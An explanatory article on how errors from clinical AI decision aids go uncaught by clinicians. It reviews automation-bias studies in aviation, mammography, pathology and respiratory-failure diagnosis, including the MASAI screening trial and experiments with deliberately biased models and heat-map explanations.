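# How AI decision aids fail unnoticed in clinical teams

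## What decision aids do, and how their errors get past clinicians

A clinical decision aid is software whose output informs a clinician's decision about a patient. Early aids followed rules that experts wrote, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders two drugs that react badly together, and hospitals still use many aids of this kind. Newer aids are built by training a program on thousands of past cases, usually with the known answer attached. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. Its developers don't specify which features of a scan or a blood test matter.

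In most uses, a doctor, nurse or pharmacist sees the aid's output and then decides. The clinician and the aid form a clinician-AI team, and the decision they reach together is what matters for the patient. Lawmakers rely on this arrangement for safety. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but experiments, first in simulated cockpits and later in medicine, show that people often fail to.

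### Kinds of aid

Some aids analyze medical images. Developers train an aid for mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on old images paired with what radiologists or biopsies found. The finished program draws a box around a suspicious spot or gives the whole image a score. It may also learn a shortcut, a feature such as the make of the scanner that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Radiology has far more of these products than any other specialty. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorizations of AI-enabled devices by the US Food and Drug Administration up to the end of 2025, 331 of them in that year alone. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of those from 2023 to 2025. The count covers devices that hospitals may buy, whether or not they use them.

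Other aids compute a patient's risk of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers train the program on the records of past patients (age, pulse, blood tests and so on) to find patterns that came before the event. The program then calculates a risk score for a patient on the ward, and an alert appears on someone's screen if the score is above a threshold chosen by the hospital. Most US hospitals run predictive models inside their electronic health records.

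An aid can also suggest a diagnosis. Electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, have long printed one next to the trace. Language models such as ChatGPT take a description of the patient and answer in prose, often with reasons. They also draft chart summaries, visit notes and replies to patients' messages. Because they have learned from enormous amounts of text what such documents usually say, they can write a sentence that is typical of those documents but false for the particular patient.

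Doctors have taken up AI fastest for drafting and summarizing. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians, of whom 39% used AI to summarize research and standards of care, 28% to summarize charts, 19% to draft replies to patients and 17% to assist with diagnosis. The AMA's release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, compares 81% of physicians using AI in 2026 with 38% in 2023. But EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026) describes the 81% as physicians whose organization uses AI in some capacity. It gives 72% for those who reported at least one known use, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The 72% looks like the fair comparison with 2023. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative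 AI by end of 2025* cites a survey of 2,174 hospitals, 31.5% of which had text-generating AI built into the health record in 2024.

Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues gathered, 88 dealt with diagnostic interpretation, much of it on images, and 11 with administration and documentation. They also distinguish three ways of working: the aid acts as an assistant or second reader, it sorts or allocates cases, or it proposes something for a human to verify and sign. Most drafted text falls into the third group, so the evidence is thinnest for some of the most common uses.

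### Measures of accuracy

Four measures recur in the literature. To illustrate them, suppose a decision aid monitors 1,000 patients on a ward, 50 of whom have sepsis.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Patients without sepsis | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the aid flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. It is low because there are so many healthy patients that even a small rate of false alarms among them produces more false alerts than true ones. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, the same aid, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would raise 8 true alerts and 99 false ones,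 and its positive predictive value would drop to about 7%.

The fourth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score, with ties counting half. With 50 patients who have sepsis and 950 who do not, there are 47,500 pairs, so a count of 42,750 gives an AUROC of 0.90. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. A high AUROC means that the model ranks patients well, but a hospital cannot work out from it how many alerts its nurses will receive or how many will be false.

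None of these figures involves a clinician. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, starts from the premise that a model's accuracy does not establish that the people using it decide more accurately.

### Following the aid when it is wrong

With a clinician involved, each case can go four ways. If the aid is right and the clinician follows it, the patient gets any benefit the aid offers; if the clinician overrides it, the patient loses that benefit. If the aid is wrong and the clinician overrides it with the correct decision, the team has caught the error. The catch rate is the share of the aid's errors that are caught like this. If the aid is wrong and the clinician follows it, the error reaches the patient with the clinician's approval.

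Psychologists first studied that last case in aviation. As computers took over more of the flying, Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA, looked at what people do when the computer fails. They described automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants and to neglect contrary evidence. It leads to commission errors, in which someone acts on a wrong output, and omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the aid did not mark the problem, mention it or raise an alert.

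Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail but their gauges could not. Even so, those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, which students without it almost never missed (0.18 on average). They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Blind faith doesn't explain these errors well, because the students put the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was 94%. The aid still improved overall performance, as students who had it handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for the others.

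Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of modern, screen-based cockpits and found that those who felt personally accountable double-checked more and erred less, although accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so an operator's own account of what went wrong may be unreliable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid did not announce (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

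Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) examined the question in medicine with a systematic review, *Automation bias*. According to its abstract, their search returned 13,821 papers, and 74 from several fields, including medicine, met the criteria. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), reports on four healthcare experiments that compared clinicians who received wrong computer advice with others who worked without it. Three used electrocardiograms, and the fourth asked nurses to find errors in infusion orders. Clinicians given the wrong advice made the matching error on 231 of 427 occasions, and those without it made the same error on 172 of 407. The pooled risk ratio is 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter.

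Clinicians with no aid made the same mistake 42% of the time. Counting only how often clinicians agree with a wrong aid therefore overstates the errors it causes, because they would have made many of them anyway. A study needs an unaided baseline, which is how well the same clinicians do on the same kind of case without the aid. Goddard prefers a stricter measure, which compares clinicians' answers before and after the advice and counts the switches from right to wrong. In four studies that allow the calculation, such switches occurred in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, correct answers rose overall from 29% to 50%, while 7% went from right to wrong. All these figures come from text-based systems of the 1990s and 2000s, and I would not apply the exact percentages to current software.

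Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both types of error against a baseline. They gave 120 medical students in their final two years nine invented patients each, and every patient's list of medicines contained one order that was dangerous for that patient. In a third of the scenarios, the prescribing system warned of the dangerous order. In another third, it did not warn of that order but warned against a safe one. In the rest, it gave no warnings, and the students knew this. Students missed the dangerous order in 49% of scenarios without warnings, 8% with correct warnings and 78% with incorrect ones. They withheld the safe medicine in 64% of scenarios with a false warning against it and 7% without warnings.

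The students had an on-screen drug reference that could settle each case and were instructed to check it. Interruptions and longer cases did not significantly affect the bias, although Goddard lists workload among its probable causes. Experienced clinicians might do better than students. The studies in her review tend to support this, but some found the bias in experienced users too.

### Why a failure can stay hidden

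A wrong output often looks just like a right one. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases; 10% led to unnecessary drugs. Atrial fibrillation is common, so seeing it on a printout gives no reason to doubt the software. People do better when the software's mistakes look odd. Goddard describes an image-reading study that found no automation bias, mostly because the software's false marks fell on things that human readers would not have picked and could easily dismiss. Language models remove much of that protection because their false statements are as fluent as their true ones. *Black Box Warning* predicts, without having measured it, that clinicians will overlook false statements for this reason.

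Some errors produce no output for a clinician to question. An aid that misses a tumour puts nothing on the screen, and a summary that leaves out an allergy reads like one for a patient who has none. On the invented ward, the aid is right 855 of the 865 times it gives no alert, so a nurse learns from experience that no alert means the patient is safe, and the ten exceptions look no different. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, a legal article, cites a study in which specialists reading ambiguous mammograms took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. Auditors also have difficulty finding these errors later, because a log of alerts doesn't record the ones the aid failed to give.

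The outcome can also appear to confirm the error. For example, a model might wrongly give a patient with a brain injury almost no chance of recovery. If the doctors and the family then stop treatment and the patient dies, anyone who compares predictions with outcomes will count the prediction as correct. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, one that changes care in a way that makes it come true. If developers train the next version on such records, it will learn the same error. In a milder case, a patient who never had an infection might receive antibiotics after a false alert and go home well, and the alert would seem to have saved them.

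### Ignoring the aid when it is right

Clinicians could avoid all these errors by ignoring the software, but that would also harm patients. Strong and colleagues found results favouring the aid in 121 of their 140 studies, mostly on short-term measures, and patients lose whatever part of that benefit is real when a clinician ignores the aid. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios, although a pharmacist had rated one of the nine dangerous orders as potentially lethal and five more as serious.

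Frequent false alarms make this fault easy to understand. On the invented ward, a nurse who dismisses all 135 alerts will be right about 70% of the time, but she will also miss 40 patients with sepsis, some of whom may die because they are treated too late.

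## Mammography: missing marks and wrong ratings

Breast radiologists have used detection software since 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved the ImageChecker. Researchers have since studied what happens when such software fails to mark a cancer and, more recently, when it suggests the wrong rating for a whole mammogram. However, a large randomized trial of newer software had good results.

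### Marks that could only help

Radiologists miss some cancers that are visible on mammograms. About half of the cancers that mammography finds are visible in hindsight on the woman's earlier films, according to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, and a second reader raises sensitivity by 5% to 15%. European screening programmes pay for a second reader. American clinics mostly relied on one reader and added software, which they came to use for more than 70% of screening examinations.

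The software, known as computer-aided detection or CAD, analyzed a digitized film and marked areas that might be abnormal. The radiologist then decided what each marked area was. Radiologists had instructions to study the films before looking at the marks. If they did so, a missing mark should do no harm, because the reader has already searched the whole film and the marks can only add to the list of suspicious areas. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, quote the claim on the ImageChecker's label that with correct use "the potential for missed lesions is not increased". They also describe how researchers had estimated the benefit by checking whether the software marked a cancer and how many unaided radiologists had thought it needed action. The estimate shows what the software could add if readers acted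 on its correct marks and did no worse when a mark was missing.

However, few of the marks were correct. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites an evaluation in which the ImageChecker marked about 90% of cancers but placed an average of 2.06 marks per case. At that rate, it would place about 2,060 marks for 1,000 women, but only five or six of the women would have a cancer to find, so a radiologist would have to dismiss nearly every mark.

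A British trial by Taylor and colleagues tested the ImageChecker with 50 readers, 30 of them radiologists and the rest radiographers and breast clinicians. Each read 180 cases twice, once with the software's marks and once without, and their sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly. But the software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers in the set, too few to show how people respond to a missing mark.

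Alberdi and his colleagues, a group of engineers and psychologists at City University in London, assembled a harder set of cases than the one used in an earlier trial. It had 60 cases, 30 with cancer, and the software had missed 20 of the 30, either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong places. They kept the total number of cases and the number of correctly marked cancers close to those in the trial, so that readers would not notice how much worse the software did on this set. Twenty readers from the trial then read the set with the marks. On average they recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, which surprised the researchers.

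To test whether the cancers were just very hard to see, the group gave the same films to 19 other readers without the marks. These readers had significantly higher sensitivity, and the difference was largest for the cancers the software had missed.

The two groups were made up of different readers, who were not randomly assigned. Radiologists made up 12 of the 20 readers with the marks and 6 of the 19 without, so a difference in qualifications would probably have favoured the aided group. All the aided readers had also encountered the software in the earlier trial, when it missed about a third of the cancers rather than two thirds. They were in a similar position to clinicians who haven't been told that their software has deteriorated.

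Patient Care, a magazine for doctors, reported a similar pattern from another early study. Radiologists identified 37.4% of unmarked cancers when working without the software and 30.1% when working with it. For marked cancers, the figures were 82.7% and 83.1%, so correct marks made almost no difference.

Neither loss could have happened if readers had searched the films fully and then used the marks only to add suspicions. They may have searched less carefully because they expected the software to catch what they missed. Or they may have noticed something, seen no mark on it and decided it was harmless. Counting recalled cancers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

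### An average that hid two effects

The British trial had found no average effect. Povyakalo and his colleagues reanalysed its data to see whether the software had helped some readers and hurt others. They measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the software. They also used the unaided readings to calculate each reader's sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The trial's 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

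They then fitted two regression models, one for readings with the marks and one for readings without. Each gave the probability that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the estimated effect of the software for that combination.

The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8) for the 44 less discriminating readers on the 45 easier cancers, most of which it had marked. It lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7) for the six best readers on the 15 hardest cancers. These changes amount to about 32 more recalls in 1,980 readings and about 13 fewer in 90, and both nearly disappear in an average over all 3,000 readings of cancers.

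The estimated loss comes from only six people, and Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory because they separated easy from hard cancers, and better from worse readers, after seeing the data. People picked for a good first score also tend to do a little worse the next time, whatever software they use. The researchers thought this an unlikely explanation because the readers' ability scores were not significantly related to their sensitivity. The result is a good reason to look for differences between readers that an average can hide, but it is a less reliable estimate of how much the best readers lose. Individual radiologists also differ widely in studies of newer software.

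Meanwhile, American researchers were studying CAD in ordinary practice. Fenton and colleagues (2007) used screening records from 43 US facilities, seven of which had introduced CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth, but the cancer detection rate did not increase significantly. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied 271 radiologists at 66 facilities and more than 300,000 women. According to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, they found that CAD did not improve radiologists' performance, and that sensitivity was significantly lower with CAD among radiologists who read both with and without it.

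Registry studies like these avoid the artificial mixture of cases in an experiment, but facilities that buy the software may differ from those that don't. The studies also can't show which cancers the software failed to mark. Still, they make it unlikely that the experiments missed a large benefit.

The way the software presented its findings may have been part of the problem. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013) compared automatic marks with a version that gave its assessment only when the reader asked about a particular spot. Automatic marks left accuracy unchanged, while the on-request version raised it from 0.57 to 0.62 on a measure related to AUROC that also requires the reader to locate the cancer. With the on-request version, readers have to notice a spot before they can ask about it, and the software doesn't give them a general impression that the film is clean.

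### A wrong rating for the whole mammogram

Newer software can do the radiologist's own task of summarizing a mammogram, by suggesting a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 means nothing abnormal, 2 means a harmless finding, and 3 means a probably harmless finding that needs an early check. Categories 4 and 5 mean increasing suspicion of cancer and are usually followed by a biopsy.

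In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond when an AI system suggests the wrong category for a mammogram. They told 27 radiologists that an AI system would suggest a category for each of 50 mammograms, but the researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the supposed system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

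Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and average experience of each group. The table combines these with the accuracy figures.

| Group | Radiologists | Average experience with mammography | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
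| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate. On average, inexperienced radiologists caught between two and three of the 12 wrong suggestions, and very experienced ones caught between five and six. Experience made no significant difference when the suggestion was right. The inexperienced group was also the most influenced by suggestions that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. Their median rating was 9 out of 10 for the system's accuracy and 2 for their own skill, so deferring to the system may have seemed sensible to them.

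None of the groups followed the system blindly, though. Radiologists rejected correct suggestions about a fifth of the time, because BI-RADS categories leave room for judgment and people disagree about them even without software.

The experiment had no unaided baseline, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge, so the table does not show how much of the fall from about 80% to about 20% was due to wrong advice. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but alone they might have managed only 60%. It is also unknown how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions they would have misrated unaided. If they would have rated half of them correctly, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points. If they would have rated only a quarter correctly, the drop was about five points. The gap in the table combines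 the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones, and possibly a difference in difficulty between the mammograms.

I would still be surprised if the harm were small, because the gap is large and the less experienced readers leaned strongly towards suggestions that were too high. The exact size is unproved and would not carry over to a clinic. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' mistakes had no consequences for patients.

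### The same readers with and without real software

A more recent experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), did include a baseline. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial product by Lunit. The product outlined suspicious regions and gave each a score up to 100, hiding any that scored below 10. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cases in which it had missed a cancer and another 14 in which it had marked something harmless.

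On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the software. The readers could find most of these cancers unaided, so the difficulty of the films does not explain the drop. Early CAD experiments had produced similar results with weaker controls. An eye tracker recorded 0.44 fixations per second on these cases with the software, against 0.47 without it, which is consistent with a less thorough search, but the difference is very small.

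The software's false marks did not make readers less accurate. On the 14 cases with harmless findings, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers recalled fewer healthy women when the software had wrongly marked something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, a normal mammogram with three marks scored at 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the software. The low scores may well have reassured them. A low-scoring mark counts as a false positive in the analysis, but a radiologist could reasonably take it to mean that the spot is probably nothing.

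Both results could also have arisen because the readers became more reluctant to recall anyone. All ten worked unaided first and with the software second, and greater reluctance in the second round would have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Sensitivity for the cancers that the software marked correctly would help to decide between this explanation and automation bias, because general reluctance should lower it and automation bias should not. The eye-tracking data lend some support to automation bias. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as finding changes in visual search only where the software was wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that the readers had little practice with the software and that it came from a single vendor.

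Such a general shift does occur. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a larger experiment with 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists read in pairs and settled disagreements by discussion. Without software, they found 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women, compared with 98% when the same examinations had gone through ordinary screening. They were evidently recalling women far more readily than they would at work. With software set to perform like a radiologist in ordinary screening, they found 75% of the cancers and cleared 86% of the healthy women. They missed 39 cancers that they had found unaided, found 16 that they had missed, and recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

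Whether that is a bad trade depends on how common cancer is. In this set, the readers found 23 fewer cancers on balance and spared 71 women a false alarm. In real screening, where nearly everyone is healthy, an equal rise in specificity would spare far more women for each cancer missed. A programme could knowingly accept that trade, but it should not accept missing cancers that its radiologists would have found alone because the screen showed no mark.

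Average results can still favour the software. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports a higher AUROC with an approved product than without it, on 150 examinations, half of which showed cancer. The Radiological Society of North America adds that the 12 radiologists looked longer at regions with actual lesions when they had the software, and that there was no evidence of a difference in mean sensitivity or specificity. These averages cover all the software's outputs, right and wrong, so the radiologists could still have caught few of its errors.

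### Anchoring and time pressure in pathology

A radiologist can accept or reject a suggested category, but a person shown a suggested number can also move their own estimate part of the way towards it. Anchoring occurs when a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in pathology, where doctors examine tissue under a microscope.

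The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this number before they test a tumour's DNA. Direct sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, and if a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above that level, the test may miss a mutation. Pathologists usually estimate by eye because counting takes too long.

Each participant judged 20 images unaided. Two weeks later, they judged the same 20 with a percentage from a real detection program shown on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The program was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, mainly because the images came from several collections and it had been trained on only one.

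To measure anchoring, the researchers looked at how far the final estimate had moved from the person's own earlier figure towards the program's:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{own estimate}}{\text{program's estimate} - \text{own estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the program, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted its number. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the program gives 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, the pathologist has crossed the 25% line and approved an inadequate sample without agreeing with the program.

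The participants' final estimates were close to the average of their own earlier estimate and the program's. In a regression model, the weights were 0.55 for their own estimate and 0.44 for the program's. With the countdown running, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced participants relied on the program less. Poor estimates from the program had less influence on participants, but still affected their answers.

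Splitting the difference is reasonable, because averaging two estimates with independent errors usually gets closer to the truth than relying on one alone. The participants' average error did shrink, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 67 of the 560 aided estimates, participants crossed the 25% line to join the program's side, and more of these switches were wrong than right. In 38 they moved from the correct side to the incorrect one, and in 29 they did the reverse.

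The 38 switches from right to wrong are 7% of all aided estimates, which falls within the 6% to 11% that Goddard calculated from older systems. The 560 aided estimates include many on which the program was right and others on which the participant had been wrong from the start, so the other 93% are not all program errors that participants caught. Some of the switches may also have nothing to do with the program, because a pathologist who judges the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give estimates on different sides of a cutoff. Measuring how often this happens would require a group who worked unaided both times.

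There were 19 of these switches with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure did not make them more common. It did seem to make the errors larger. The wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but 19 cases in each condition are too few for much confidence. Rosbach and colleagues note that a ten-second countdown poorly imitates a pathologist's real working day, in which the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

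### MASAI: more cancers found with less reading

The best evidence for AI aids in mammography comes from the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). It randomized about 106,000 women in the national screening programme to ordinary reading or reading with AI support.

Standard mammogram reading in Europe already includes a human safeguard. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the process in Germany, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague, and the programme recalls the woman only if suspicion remains afterwards. Sweden also uses two readers.

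In MASAI's other group, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on the higher-scoring examinations, marks on the suspicious areas. Early CAD added marks after a radiologist had searched the films and did not affect how many people read them. In MASAI, the score determined which examinations got a second reader. This saved work but also created a new way to fail. If the software gives a low score to a mammogram with cancer, only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist sees a reassuringly low score.

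The results so far suggest that such losses are smaller than the gains. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group without AI, a relative increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Reading workload fell by 44%. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, 1.5% of each group had a false alarm.

Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm, and dangerous ones might still have been missed, so the completed trial counted interval cancers, which come to light after a negative screen and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out a large increase but does not establish a decrease. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.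 There were 75 invasive interval cancers with AI support and 89 without, and 38 and 48 that had grown beyond the smallest stage. These differences are encouraging, but the counts are only descriptive. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused trouble), and it was not designed to show whether radiologists get worse at reading mammograms without AI.

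These are the numbers that matter to a woman deciding whether to attend a programme like this one, and they are good. They are consistent with the experiments on missing marks, because a programme can find more cancers overall even if its radiologists catch fewer of the ones the software misses. Suppose the software misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and radiologists' sensitivity on those ten drops by 32 points, as it did for the readers Taib and colleagues tested. The radiologists would then miss about three more cancers. An improvement of only four points on the other 90 would make up for that.

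No one can calculate the catch rate from totals like MASAI's either. For example, two hypothetical screening teams might each examine 100 women with cancer and detect the cancer in 80.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the aid flags | 90 | 70 |
| Flagged cancers the radiologists recall | 79 | 68 |
| Cancers the aid misses | 10 | 30 |
| Missed cancers the radiologists recall anyway | 1 | 12 |
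| Catch rate for missed cancers | 10% | 40% |
| Sensitivity of the team | 80% | 80% |

A trial that reported only cancers found and interval cancers would give both teams the same result. It would count all interval cancers together, whether the tumour was invisible or absent at screening, the aid flagged it and the radiologist dismissed it, or both missed it. To calculate the catch rate, researchers would have to link each cancer to the score and marks that the radiologist saw, and they would still lack an unaided baseline.

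Team A's good result depends on the aid continuing to miss very little. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that a software update to the aid or the mammography machine can change how well the aid performs. She adds that even experienced radiologists who are used to the aid performing well may not notice the change.

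## Acute respiratory failure: biased models, explanations and withheld predictions

Clauser warned about an aid that changes after radiologists have come to trust it. An aid that has learned a shortcut can also be wrong about one group of patients from the day a hospital installs it, and still pass its tests. Researchers at the University of Michigan ran two experiments on how clinicians respond to wrong predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs can no longer keep enough oxygen in the blood. In the first, some clinicians saw an explanation with each prediction, which might have helped them notice a bias. In the second, the researchers hid the predictions most likely to do harm.

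### How a chest drain gives away the answer

A lung collapses when air leaks into the space between it and the chest wall. Doctors often let the air out through a chest drain, a plastic tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. They then take more X-rays to check that the lung is expanding again, so an archive of images labelled "collapsed lung" can include many from patients who already have a drain.

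A program trained on that archive can rely on any feature that predicts the label. The edge of a collapsed lung is a thin, faint line, but a drain is easy to detect. If most patients with the label have a drain and few others do, the program can get most answers right by detecting drains. It then works worst for patients whose collapsed lung is still untreated, who most need an aid to find it.

An ordinary test won't reveal this, because the test images usually come from the same archive. Suppose they include 100 collapsed lungs, 80 with a drain and 20 without, and the program flags 76 of the 80 but only 8 of the 20. Its overall sensitivity of 84% looks respectable, but its sensitivity for the untreated patients is 40%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described this problem in 2020 as hidden stratification, with the chest drain as one example. A developer can find it by recording which patients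 have a drain and testing the two groups separately, but someone must first suspect that drains matter.

Sometimes the recorded diagnoses are wrong. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, quote an example from Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist on the Michigan team. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn to associate being female with lower risk. Testing the model separately on women might not expose the error, because the records used to check its answers would contain the same missed diagnoses.

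### Heat maps that did not expose the bias

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) reports the first Michigan experiment, a vignette study with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at hospitals in 13 US states. Each participant read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways. A patient can have more than one of these.

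For six of the cases, participants also saw a model's predictions. Some came from a model trained to be reasonably accurate, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave every patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. According to The Hospitalist, 226 participants saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanation was a heat map, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray marking the areas that most influenced the prediction. For a model biased by age, the heat map could highlight low bone density, which is common in old people but isn't a sign of pneumonia.

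Participants' diagnoses were correct about 73% of the time without the model. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of prediction added to or subtracted from that figure.

| Source of the prediction | Without a heat map | With a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to about 62%, or about 64% with a heat map. The predictions added about 11 wrong judgments per 100, and the heat maps prevented at most two of those. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall with heat maps to argue that transparency can be counterproductive. This experiment shows that heat maps failed to protect clinicians, but it does not show that they made matters worse, because accuracy fell further without them.

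To detect the bias from a heat map, a clinician has to know that the colour marks influence on the prediction and not disease, notice that it lies on bone, realize that bone density has no bearing on pneumonia, and then reject a prediction that may look sensible. Many 85-year-olds in respiratory failure do have pneumonia, so a high score for one of them would not be surprising. Ribs also overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a coloured patch over a rib could look like a patch over diseased lung. A heat map shows where the influential pixels are but not how the model uses them. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, says the clinician has to understand both what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself.

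Without heat maps, the loss from biased predictions was about four times the gain from standard ones. At those rates, biased predictions for about one patient in five would cancel the model's benefit. Participants might have behaved differently with real patients, or after months of working with a model and seeing how its predictions turned out.

### Explanations in other experiments

Other experiments with image explanations have mostly found little effect on accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of its included studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

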